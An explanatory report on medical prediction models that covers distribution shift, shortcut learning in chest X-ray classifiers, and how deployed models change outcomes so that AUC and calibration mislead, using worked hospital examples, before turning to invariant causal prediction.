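# Invariance and out-of-distribution generalisation as alternatives to accuracy metrics for prediction models that change the data they are judged on

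## Prediction models, shifting data and spurious correlations

A prediction model estimates the probability of some outcome from facts about a case. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk of dying, relapsing or being readmitted, and banks use them to estimate a borrower's risk of default. Two bodies of research study how these models go wrong in use. The first is about how data differ between places and periods, so that a pattern which helped in training can vanish elsewhere. Its researchers look for relationships that hold everywhere (invariance) and test models on settings absent from the training data (out-of-distribution generalisation). The second studies what happens when people act on predictions and their actions change the outcomes. Accuracy after deployment then depends on both how good the model was and what people did because of it. It is an open question whether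 tools from the first body of research can replace the accuracy metrics that the second has put in doubt. The best-documented cases come from medicine.

### From a prediction to a decision

X stands for the features of a case (age, blood pressure, the pixels of an X-ray), Y for an outcome that either happens (1) or does not (0), and T for an action that may affect that outcome. A model f turns X into a number between 0 and 1. To use that number, a hospital usually sets a threshold λ and treats only patients whose f(X) is above it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses this set-up. The same rule applies whether Y is a bad outcome or a good one, and the paper gives examples of both. Doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and in a pandemic they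 may reserve scarce ventilators for patients with a good predicted outcome.

Deploying the model introduces a new treatment policy in place of the existing one, even if that was only the habit of treating everyone. The effect on patients depends on how well the treatment works for those who gain or lose it. The model f contains no information about that, because it was built to predict Y from X.

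### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination, one of the two main properties on which researchers judge such models, is how well a model ranks cases that have the outcome above cases that do not. For any cut-off on the score, the true positive rate is the share of cases with the outcome that score above it, and the false positive rate is the share of cases without the outcome that do. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first rate against the second for every possible cut-off, and the area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) interprets the AUC as the probability that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an expected AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

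When a score takes only two values, high and low, the AUC reduces to simple arithmetic. Draw one case with the outcome and one without. The ranking is right if the first scores high and the second low, which has probability TPR × (1 − FPR), and the two tie if both are high or both are low. Count the ties at half and the terms collapse to

AUC = 0.5 + 0.5 × (TPR − FPR).

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. Among patients given a predicted risk of 0.3, for example, 30% should go on to have the outcome. In symbols, E[Y | f(X) = a] = a for every predicted risk a.

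A model can discriminate well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Halving every predicted risk ruins a model's calibration but leaves its AUC unchanged, because the patients' ranking stays the same. A model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

Neither measure involves T. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) goes further and finds no use of the ROC curve that coherently informs a clinical decision. A doctor has the score and needs the probability of illness given that score, whereas the ROC curve plots the probability of scoring above a threshold given that the patient is or isn't ill. That verdict is severe, because a ranking has some use when a ward has ten beds and thirty candidates. But the AUC assesses a ranking by risk, and staff would want to rank patients by how much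 a bed would help them.

### Graphs, interventions and potential outcomes

A causal graph shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. The variables with arrows into Y are its causal parents. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the training method of that name, uses a graph with three points, X₁ → Y → X₂. Y equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus further noise. Both X₁ and X₂ help to predict Y, but only X₁ causes it.

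An intervention replaces the mechanism behind one variable and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. In the same example, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the equation for X₂ with the constant one million. X₂ then carries no information about Y, and a predictor that puts any weight on it makes very large errors, while X₁ predicts Y as well as before. A thermometer reading is like X₂ because it is a very good sign of fever until someone heats the thermometer in hot tea.

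A potential outcome, Y₁ or Y₀, is the outcome a case would have if someone set T to 1 or to 0. Each patient reveals only one of the two, because nobody is both treated and untreated. The effect of treatment for patients with features x is the difference between P(Y₁ = 1 | X = x) and P(Y₀ = 1 | X = x). The risk that turns up in hospital records is a blend of the two, with π(x) for the share of such patients who get treated:

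P(Y = 1 | X = x) = (1 − π(x)) × P(Y₀ = 1 | X = x) + π(x) × P(Y₁ = 1 | X = x).

(This holds if, among patients with the same x, treatment does not depend on anything else that matters for the outcome.) Suppose 40% of a group of patients return to hospital within a month if nobody follows up, and 20% if a nurse calls them. A model trained on data from when nobody called correctly learns a risk of 0.4. The hospital then uses the model to flag the group, and a nurse calls every patient in it. The observed risk falls to 0.2, so the model's predictions are now twice the observed rate, even though the patients are the same sort of people as before.

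### Environments and shifts

An environment, or domain, is a setting, such as one hospital or one region in one decade, whose data all follow one joint distribution of X and Y. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is used on. Since P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X), a shift can come from a change in either factor. A change in P(X) alone is usually called covariate shift. The mix of cases differs, but the risk for given features stays the same. A change in P(Y | X), which alters that risk, is usually called concept shift.

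Covariate shift is the milder of the two. A model that has learned P(Y | X) correctly over the whole range of X stays correct when the mix of cases changes, although it may still fail on kinds of case that were rare or missing in training. Under concept shift, the relationship it learned no longer holds. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, trace concept shift to two patterns in the causal graph. A feature may share a hidden common cause with the outcome, or it may be an effect of the outcome, like the thermometer reading. In both patterns the feature predicts Y without causing it, and the strength of the link can differ between environments.

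An association of that sort is a spurious correlation. It holds in the training data, so a model that minimises its average error there will use it. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cows and camels, where cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand. A network trained on those pictures can succeed by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another, the difference suggests that the background is unreliable. Pooling and shuffling the pictures, which is standard practice in machine learning, discards this evidence.

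### Chest X-rays that gave away their hospital

The cow example is a thought experiment, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured a real case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

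The network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the researchers scored the same network within each source, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, which shows that much of the 0.931 came from distinguishing the two hospitals.

A separate network identified the source of the image correctly for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The source alone also predicts pneumonia well. A model that ignored the picture and scored every Mount Sinai image high and every NIH image low would have a true positive rate of 91.5%, because 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai. Its false positive rate would be 20.1%, because 27,881 of the 138,648 images without pneumonia also came from there. For two-valued scores like these, the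 area under the ROC curve (AUC) is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.915 − 0.201), or about 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for this ranking on their test images, which is strong by the usual standards.

An experiment strengthens the case, still unproven, that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue. The researchers drew new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied the pneumonia rate at each while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the network did better on the pooled test data but not in Indiana. These results call for some caution, because Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia images and networks trained on a single hospital showed no significant drop there.

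The problem was worse for COVID-19 detectors. Many research groups had taken their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so any difference between the collections perfectly separated positive from negative images. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models and found that they lost half of their performance on images from other hospitals. Simpler networks did no better. One cue was the small letter that radiographers place on the film to mark left and right, which differed in style between the collections. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

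DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing a model on data from a new hospital can fail to expose a shortcut. Their models used the patient's position in the frame as a cue, and that cue happened to carry over to the second dataset, so relying on it did not lower the external score. More data does not necessarily help either, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically viable models. Better data can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports telltale differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a popular open dataset, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. It tested only for those two cues, however, so the curated collections may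 still contain others.

### Shifts from outside and shifts the model causes

Indiana's patients would have differed from Mount Sinai's whether or not anybody had built a pneumonia detector. That makes the change an external shift. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give a plainer example, a program that predicts car crashes, trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. Winter comes regardless of the program. (Which factor moves depends on what the program records. If road surface is among its features, snow changes P(X). If it is not, the same speed on the same bend now leads to more crashes, and P(Y | X) has changed.)

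Their other example is a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, drivers brake and the collision does not happen. This report uses the term model-induced shift for a change in the data that happens because the model is in use. Krueger and colleagues call it an auto-induced shift, and others call it performative or endogenous.

The two cases can look alike in the records. Suppose the warning goes off in 100 situations, of which 60 would have ended in a collision, and thanks to the warnings only 3 do. An engineer who checks predictions against outcomes will count 97 false alarms, including the 57 warnings that prevented collisions, because the data don't record prevented collisions. The warning system's accuracy has fallen because it prevented collisions, whereas falling accuracy on snow means that the program has a defect, which winter data would help to repair.

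Shifts caused by the model can also affect either factor, as the hospital examples in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) show. A triage system may change P(X) by altering which patients turn up. A readmission model that triggers preventive care changes P(Y | X), as with the nurse's calls. These changes can be harmful. If a high predicted risk of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of the prediction, and the model will look highly accurate. A separate line of work, performative prediction, studies how to train models whose deployment alters their own data.

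Research on invariance developed around failures like the X-ray example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues instead study one specific change, the change in treatment policy that a model brings about, and are mainly concerned with its effect on patients. They add that current guidelines for validating clinical models cover only discrimination and calibration, not the newer invariance metrics. For any model that guides decisions, we should therefore ask both whether it relies on associations that will break in another environment and whether people are better off because someone uses it. A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the other.

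## What discrimination and calibration show after deployment

Hospitals that deploy a prediction model are often told to keep measuring its AUC and to worry if it drops. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (*Patterns*, April 2025) worked out when this advice misleads, and proved that a model can harm patients while its AUC rises or help them while its AUC falls.

### A cancer model that ranks patients better as more of them die

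Their main example is radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer people. A medical centre that has been treating everyone therefore decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. The centre trains a model on past records to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they get a low score and no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, and in the example slow-growing tumours do not respond at all. The centre therefore ends up treating only patients who do not benefit.

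A hypothetical example with 1,000 patients, half with slow tumours and half with fast ones, shows what happens to the AUC. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive six months, a total of 600 survivors. The model learns these two rates, and the centre then treats only patients with a predicted survival above 60%. The slow group still has 350 survivors, but survival in the untreated fast group drops to 30%, or 150 people, so the total falls to 500.

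Before deployment, 350 of the 600 survivors had the high score (58.3%), as did 150 of the 400 patients who died (37.5%). For a score with two values, the AUC is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.583 − 0.375), or 0.60. After deployment, 350 of the 500 survivors had the high score (70%), as did 150 of the 500 patients who died (30%), so the AUC is 0.70. The monitoring report shows an improvement although 100 more patients died. The score does rank patients better than before, because more of the patients with the low score now die.

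Doctors do use predictions to decide when to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook a treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Whether those patients lose anything depends on how well the treatment would have worked for them, which a prognostic score does not measure. Withholding treatment can also harm a group that received poor care in the past. An accurate model predicts bad outcomes for its members, and those outcomes continue if doctors respond by withholding effective treatment.

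*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes another hypothetical case. A model trained on old records gives a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The unit excludes patients below 10% from ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The patient dies without it, and the next version of the model is trained on data that include the death.

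### Definitions and assumptions

Let π(x) be the share of patients with features x who get the treatment, which here is always 0 or 1. The old policy is π₀, and the new policy, π_f, treats patients only if f(x) is above the threshold λ.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model f with threshold λ self-fulfilling if its AUC under the new policy is at least as high as under the old one (AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π₀)). The definition includes the threshold because changing it changes whose treatment is affected. The term is broader here than in ordinary speech, since it also covers models whose AUC stays the same and models whose predictions come true to everybody's advantage.

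A model is harmful for the group with features x if that group does worse under the new policy than under the old. When Y = 1 is a good outcome such as survival, this means

P_f(Y = 1 | X = x) < P₀(Y = 1 | X = x),

where the subscripts stand for the data after and before deployment. When Y = 1 is a bad outcome, the inequality turns round. The yardstick is the old policy and not the best possible one, and only Y counts, so side effects and costs do not enter.

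The assumptions are strict. X has only two values, such as slow and fast tumours, and deployment does not change the mix of patients, P(X). The old policy treated either all of these patients or none of them, and the new policy treats only one group. Deployment therefore changes the treatment of exactly one group. The low-score group loses treatment if the hospital used to treat everyone, and the high-score group gains it if the hospital used to treat no one. Nothing changes for the other patients, so harm to the affected group is also harm on average.

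### Why the AUC rises or falls

Let h be the rate of Y = 1 in the high-score group and l the rate in the low-score group. Let p be the share of patients in the high-score group and m the overall rate of Y = 1. Putting these into the formula for a two-valued score gives

AUC = 0.5 + 0.5 × p(1 − p)(h − l) / (m(1 − m)).

The AUC therefore depends on the gap between the groups, but m also changes whenever h or l does, so it is not obvious which way the AUC will move. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove case by case that the AUC goes up whenever h rises or l falls, and down whenever h falls or l rises.

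Suppose both outcomes occur in each group, before and after deployment. If treatment never lowers the chance of Y = 1 in either group, then giving it to the high-score group cannot lower h, and taking it from the low-score group cannot raise l. The AUC therefore cannot fall, and the model is self-fulfilling. If treatment lowers the chance of Y = 1 in both groups, the AUC falls and the model is not self-fulfilling. A good treatment raises the chance of Y = 1 when Y = 1 means survival and lowers it when Y = 1 means a heart attack.

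Taking treatment away harms a group if the treatment was helping, and introducing it harms a group if the treatment makes things worse. The paper shows that neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on historical data. As far as the mathematics goes, a model with a high AUC at ten outside hospitals is as likely to meet the condition for harm as a model with a low one.

In the reverse of the radiotherapy example, a good model loses accuracy. The figures are again invented. Of 1,000 people, half have a 10% risk of a heart attack and half have a 40% risk. Without preventive treatment, 250 of them have heart attacks. A model then identifies the high-risk half, doctors treat them, and their risk drops to 20%, which reduces the total to 150 heart attacks.

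Before deployment, 200 of the 250 people with a heart attack had the high score (80%), as did 300 of the 750 without one (40%), so the AUC was 0.70. After deployment, 100 of the 150 people with a heart attack had the high score (66.7%), as did 400 of the 850 without one (47.1%), so the AUC fell to 0.60. Using the model prevented 100 heart attacks but lowered its AUC, a case that Van Amsterdam and colleagues call "beneficial self-defeating". A manager who judged the model by its AUC might switch it off and lose that benefit. If a better treatment cut the high-risk group's rate to 5%, the AUC would be about 0.41, worse than random guessing.

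### Reading harm from the change in AUC

Someone who knows the old policy and whether Y = 1 is good or bad can infer the effect on patients from the change in AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the eight possible combinations, and the fourth column below shows what must have happened in each.

| Y = 1 is | Old policy | AUC after deployment | What happened to the affected group | Deployment was |
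|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | Treat everyone | Higher | Low scorers lost treatment and did worse | Harmful |
| Desirable | Treat everyone | Lower | Low scorers lost treatment and did better | Beneficial |
| Desirable | Treat no one | Higher | High scorers gained treatment and did better | Beneficial |
| Desirable | Treat no one | Lower | High scorers gained treatment and did worse | Harmful |
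| Undesirable | Treat everyone | Higher | Low scorers lost treatment and did better | Beneficial |
| Undesirable | Treat everyone | Lower | Low scorers lost treatment and did worse | Harmful |
| Undesirable | Treat no one | Higher | High scorers gained treatment and did worse | Harmful |
| Undesirable | Treat no one | Lower | High scorers gained treatment and did better | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy model is in the top row and the heart attack model is in the bottom row. Of the rows where AUC rises, two show harm and two show benefit, and the same is true of the rows where it falls. The change in AUC alone therefore does not show whether patients benefited.

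If a treatment works in both groups, the AUC adds nothing, even for someone who knows the other two facts. Whether the hospital gives the treatment to high scorers or takes it from low scorers, the AUC rises if Y = 1 means survival and falls if Y = 1 means a heart attack. It therefore doesn't show whether the model led the hospital to treat more people or fewer, which is all that matters. The table is informative only when nobody knows whether the treatment works for the group whose care changed, because then the AUC shows the direction of the effect.

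Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to check afterwards whether a hospital did harm by deploying a model without a proper test. They don't recommend it for evaluating new models.

### Do these cases need extreme numbers?

To find out, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated AUCs and outcomes for a large grid of imaginary populations. The outcome followed a logistic model,

log-odds of Y = 1: β₀ + βₓx + βₜt + βₓₜxt,

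with β₀ = −0.5, which is a 38% chance for an untreated patient with x = 0. Patients with x = 1 made up 20% or 50% of the population, and with no treatment their odds of Y = 1 were between 1.1 and 2.5 times as high. Treatment multiplied the odds by something between 1/2.5 and 2.5. The last term, with the same range, let the treatment work differently in the two groups. With two possible old policies and two meanings of Y, the grid has 4,840 settings, from which the researchers dropped those where both groups had the same risk in the historical data.

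The results agreed with the eight-row table throughout. Harmful models with a rising AUC appeared even when treatment effects were moderate and did not differ strongly between the two groups. They also appeared when the treatment helped one group and hurt the other, where the propositions give no guarantee either way. In some of the harmful settings, the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Some of these cases, but not all, disappeared when the grid was restricted to treatments that are beneficial on average, which is roughly what a treatment must show in trials before it reaches the market. Harm with a rising AUC therefore does not require unusual numbers, but the grid can't show how often it happens because its settings don't come from real hospitals.

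In *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) use another simulation to study how to evaluate, before deployment, models that alert staff to intervene. In records from before the alerts were introduced, a true positive is a patient who would have triggered an alert and later had the bad outcome. The number of true positives is the maximum number of bad outcomes the alert could prevent. If the intervention reduces every patient's risk by the same proportion, the model with more true positives also prevents more bad outcomes. Otherwise it may not. For example, one model might identify patients who are too ill to respond to the intervention and another might identify patients who would respond, yet both could have the same sensitivity.

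Schuler and colleagues simulated patients as points moving along a line. A point that went too far right had the bad outcome, and the intervention pushed it left but could come too late. The researchers counted true positives in old data and then ran a simulated trial with 1,000 patients in each arm.

| Risk at which the alert goes off | True positives in old data | Outcomes prevented in the trial |
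|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 702 | 606 |
| 0.4 | 348 | 74 |
| 0.6 | 98 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 27 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 doubled the true positives but multiplied the prevented outcomes by eight, presumably because the earlier alerts left time for the push to work. In the last row, the trial result is above the supposed ceiling, which can happen by chance because both numbers are estimates. Points on a line are much simpler than patients, but late treatment is a familiar problem in hospitals, and a count of true positives does not reveal it.

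### A model that stays calibrated

Calibration responds differently from the AUC, and a calibration check would detect the changes in both examples. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 50% survival for the fast-tumour group, but 30% survived. In the heart attack example, it predicted a 40% risk, but 20% had a heart attack.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is no accident. Take a model that was calibrated on the historical data, and a new policy that treats one group and not the other. The model is still calibrated after deployment if and only if, for every x, either the treatment policy did not change or the treatment has no effect on Y. The reason is visible in one line:

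P_f(Y = 1 | x) − P₀(Y = 1 | x) = (π_f(x) − π₀(x)) × (P(Y₁ = 1 | x) − P(Y₀ = 1 | x)).

If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, the left side is zero, so one of the two factors on the right must also be zero. Requiring good calibration in both periods amounts to requiring a model that changed no outcomes. Calibration in both periods is also a kind of invariance, so the theorem limits what invariance can show about a model that changes care.

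The paper concludes that a model of this sort is not useful for treatment decisions, which goes too far. The medical centre in the example wanted to reduce overtreatment. Suppose its model had identified the patients for whom radiotherapy has no effect on survival, and the centre had withheld radiotherapy from those patients alone. Survival would have stayed the same, the model would have remained calibrated, and the patients would have avoided the side effects. The theorem shows that such a model had no effect on Y, but the model may still have other benefits.

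The proof also depends on X having only two values, so that each score belongs to one kind of patient. A real model gives the same score to many kinds of patient, and changes in their risks can cancel out. Say that everyone with a score of 0.4 gets a drug, which lowers the risk to 0.3 for half of them and raises it to 0.5 for the other half. The observed rate is still 40%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated at that score even though the drug changed every patient's risk.

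Even so, a calibration check shows the direction of the change, which the AUC does not. A lower rate than predicted is good if the outcome is a heart attack and bad if it is survival. If the model was well calibrated before deployment and nothing else has changed, the difference between observed and predicted rates in each group is the effect of the deployment. But a new drug or a bad flu season would produce the same sort of gap. A technician who sees "poor calibration" in a report and refits the model will remove the gap without anyone having asked what caused it.

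### "Victims of their own success"

In medical informatics, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) pointed out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the better the model and the intervention work, the faster the model appears to degrade.

Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues agreed in a letter published the same year, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, but thought another consequence more serious. Hospital records blend treated and untreated risk, so high-risk patients whom doctors treated successfully look like low-risk patients. In the heart attack example, a model retrained after deployment would estimate a risk of 20% for people whose risk without treatment is 40%. A hospital that treats only patients above 25% would then stop treating them, and their risk would go back up. Sperrin and colleagues conclude that a model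 meant to guide an intervention should estimate a patient's risk without it.

The medical news service HealthDay reported a simulation of this effect in intensive care, using models that predict death and models that predict acute kidney injury. The researchers held sensitivity (the true positive rate) at 90% and measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. Retraining a mortality model once on data that its own use had changed lowered its specificity by 9 to 39 percent. When the researchers built a mortality model after a kidney injury model was already in use, the loss was 8 to 15 percent. When the two models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent.

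The researchers' explanation is that the models learn a link between how ill patients are on arrival and how they fare, and successful treatment weakens that link. The wide ranges suggest that the size of the loss depends heavily on the circumstances. The result for the newly built model is the most awkward for a hospital, because that model had never influenced anyone's care. A different model had changed its training data, so a hospital that runs several models may have no records unaffected by a model left to train or test on.

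### Two readings of a low AUC

The best-known disappointing result for a deployed model concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals have installed a model that predicts its onset, supplied by Epic, a maker of electronic health record software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that calibration was also poor and gives the study period as December 2018 to October 2019.

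The natural explanation for the fall in AUC is that the model does not work well outside the data Epic built it on. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that the AUC would also have fallen if staff had acted on the scores and prevented sepsis in the patients with the highest ones. In that case, the model would have been helping patients, and removing it would hurt them.

For the benign reading to hold, staff would have had to prevent a large share of sepsis cases. Suppose that an alert marks a fifth of all stays, and that sepsis develops in 15.5% of those and 4.9% of the others. The overall rate is then 7% and the AUC is 0.63, as in the study. For the same alert to have had an AUC of 0.75 before anyone acted on it, about 35% of the marked stays would have had to end in sepsis, so staff would have needed to prevent more than half of those cases. That would be a large effect for an alert,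 especially since early antibiotics and fluids are usually recommended because they reduce deaths from sepsis, whereas this model predicts its onset. The benign reading also requires that staff saw the scores during those months and changed their care because of them.

Some other explanations have nothing to do with treatment. One is that the hospital and the company were predicting different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but calls the company's definition of sepsis, which relies on billing codes alone, imprecise.

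Another is the mix of patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be hard to tell apart from very sick patients' other illnesses. A different mix can also lower the AUC when every patient's predicted risk is exactly right. In the heart attack example, the two untreated groups have risks of 10% and 40%. If each group makes up half of the patients, the AUC is 0.70. If the high-risk group makes up 90%, the AUC is about 0.56, because fewer of the comparisons are between a high-risk patient and a low-risk one.

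Such differences may account for much of the spread in later tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations of the first Epic model. At the hospital Wong and colleagues studied, the AUC was 0.63. Poor generalisation, differing definitions and a harder mix of patients seem more likely explanations than a large success that the AUC hid. But the AUC is compatible with all of these, so someone deciding whether to switch the model off would need to know what happened to patients.

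### When the old policy was mixed

Van Amsterdam and colleagues deliberately kept their set-up simple. They leave several extensions to future work, including features with more than two values, policies without a threshold, and old policies that varied between patients or left treatment partly to chance. They add that a model might harm a subgroup defined by a variable outside its inputs, which a check on the model's own risk groups could miss.

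The assumption about the old policy is the most likely to fail. Hospitals seldom treat everyone or no one, and the eight-row table no longer applies once they have treated some but not all patients in each group. In the next example, whose figures are again invented, two hospitals each have enough ventilators for half their patients and have so far allocated them by lottery. Both then use a model to give them to the half with the better prognosis.

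| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Good prognosis: survival with and without a ventilator | 80% and 60% | 90% and 50% |
| Poor prognosis: survival with and without a ventilator | 50% and 10% | 40% and 20% |
| Survival under the lottery, good and poor prognosis | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% |
| Survival under the model, good and poor prognosis | 80% and 10% | 90% and 20% |
| AUC before and after | 0.70 and 0.85 | 0.70 and 0.85 |
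| Overall survival before and after | 50% and 45% | 50% and 55% |

The hospitals had the same policy before the model was deployed, Y means the same thing in both, and their AUCs rose by the same amount. Yet the model leads to five more deaths per hundred patients in one hospital and five fewer in the other. The hospitals differ in which group benefits more from a ventilator, and the AUC does not depend on that. In both hospitals, patients with a poor prognosis do worse than before, which the average outcome does not show.

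### What monitoring still detects

Monitoring is still useful for the problems it was designed to find. If a laboratory changes its units, a data feed breaks or a new kind of patient starts to arrive, the AUC or the calibration will often show it. Sperrin and colleagues agree with Lenert and colleagues that models in clinical use need robust surveillance. Their main worry is that hospitals that update their models in batches may notice a decline, and act on it, much too late. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes a system meant to shorten that delay, which compares predictions with outcomes as they come in, warns the technical team when the two diverge, and selects the data to use for an update. The system was highly accurate in tests on simulated data.

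An alarm of this kind shows that the relation between predictions and outcomes has changed, but not why, and the right response depends on the cause. Refitting makes sense if the laboratory changed its units. But if nurses have been preventing the outcome, a refitted model will underestimate the risk their patients would face without that care.

Survival among patients whose treatment the model did not alter can help show whether the model caused a decline. In the radiotherapy example, these are the people with slow tumours, who got radiotherapy both before and after deployment. Their survival should still be 70%. If it has dropped as well, something other than the model is affecting survival. If it has held steady while survival in the fast-tumour group fell from 50% to 30%, the new treatment rule is the most likely cause, although another change that affected only fast tumours would produce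 the same pattern. The centre can get these survival rates from the records it already uses to calculate its AUC, and they show the hundred extra deaths that raised the AUC.

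## Why predictors built on causes stay valid across environments

Monitoring can reveal that a model does badly at a new hospital, but only after the hospital has used it on patients. Researchers who study invariance try to prevent this failure by finding relationships that hold at both old and new hospitals, and causal relationships are natural candidates. A blocked artery leads to a heart attack in much the same way in Indiana as in New York, but radiographers in the two places may mark their films differently.

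### Causal mechanisms and autonomy

Let pa(Y) stand for the causal parents of Y, and suppose that

Y = g(pa(Y), noise),

where the noise is independent of the parents. The probability of Y given its parents then depends only on the function g and the distribution of the noise. An intervention on the parents, or on any other variable besides Y, can change how often each combination of parent values occurs, but not how Y responds to those values. P(Y | pa(Y)) therefore stays the same under every intervention that leaves the equation for Y alone. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof "trivial", but the result is useful. For a model that uses exactly the parents of Y, a change of environment is only a covariate shift, the milder kind.

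The model needs all the direct causes, because indirect causes, or only some of the direct ones, may not be enough (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015, *Causal inference using invariant prediction*). Suppose salt raises blood pressure and high blood pressure causes strokes. A model that predicts strokes from salt intake works until doctors in some region start prescribing blood pressure pills, which weaken the link between salt and blood pressure. A model based on blood pressure still works if the pills do nothing else.

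This idea comes from econometrics. Bühlmann credits the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who recognised in 1943 that causal variables lead to invariance and returned to the subject in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Many economists regard that monograph as the founding document of modern econometrics, although Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, notes that they interpret its significance very differently. Economists call the property autonomy. The proceedings of a *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* attribute the concept to the economist Ragnar Frisch, who called a feature of an economy, such as a parameter, autonomous if it stays the same when other things change. A government planning a new tax needs such features because correlations from before the tax may not hold afterwards.

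Invariance always concerns some particular set of changes, as *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) emphasises, and a model may be invariant to some changes but not to others. Economists know the problem from the Lucas critique of 1976. An economy consists of people who can adapt their behaviour to a new policy, so it is debatable how far invariance helps to predict what the policy will do. (Doctors can adapt to a risk score too.)

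### Invariant causal prediction

Haavelmo reasoned from causes to invariance. Peters and colleagues go the other way and use invariance in the data to find the causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, needs data from at least two environments, but nobody has to know what makes the environments differ. It has three steps:

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, test whether its relation to Y is the same in all environments. In a linear model, this means that a regression of Y on the subset has the same weights and the same error variance everywhere.
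2. Accept every subset that the test does not reject at some level α, such as 5%.
3. Report only the features that belong to all the accepted subsets.

This example reuses the graph X₁ → Y → X₂ from Arjovsky and colleagues. The noise in Y now has variance 1, the noise added to Y in X₂ has variance v, and all means are zero. In environment A, X₁ has variance 1 and v is 0.25, so X₂ is a close copy of Y. In environment B, X₁ has variance 4 and v is also 4, so X₂ is a poor copy. With unlimited data, the regressions give the following results.

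| Features | Weights in A | Weights in B | Error variance in A | Error variance in B | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 | No |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| X₂ | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 2.22 | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | No |

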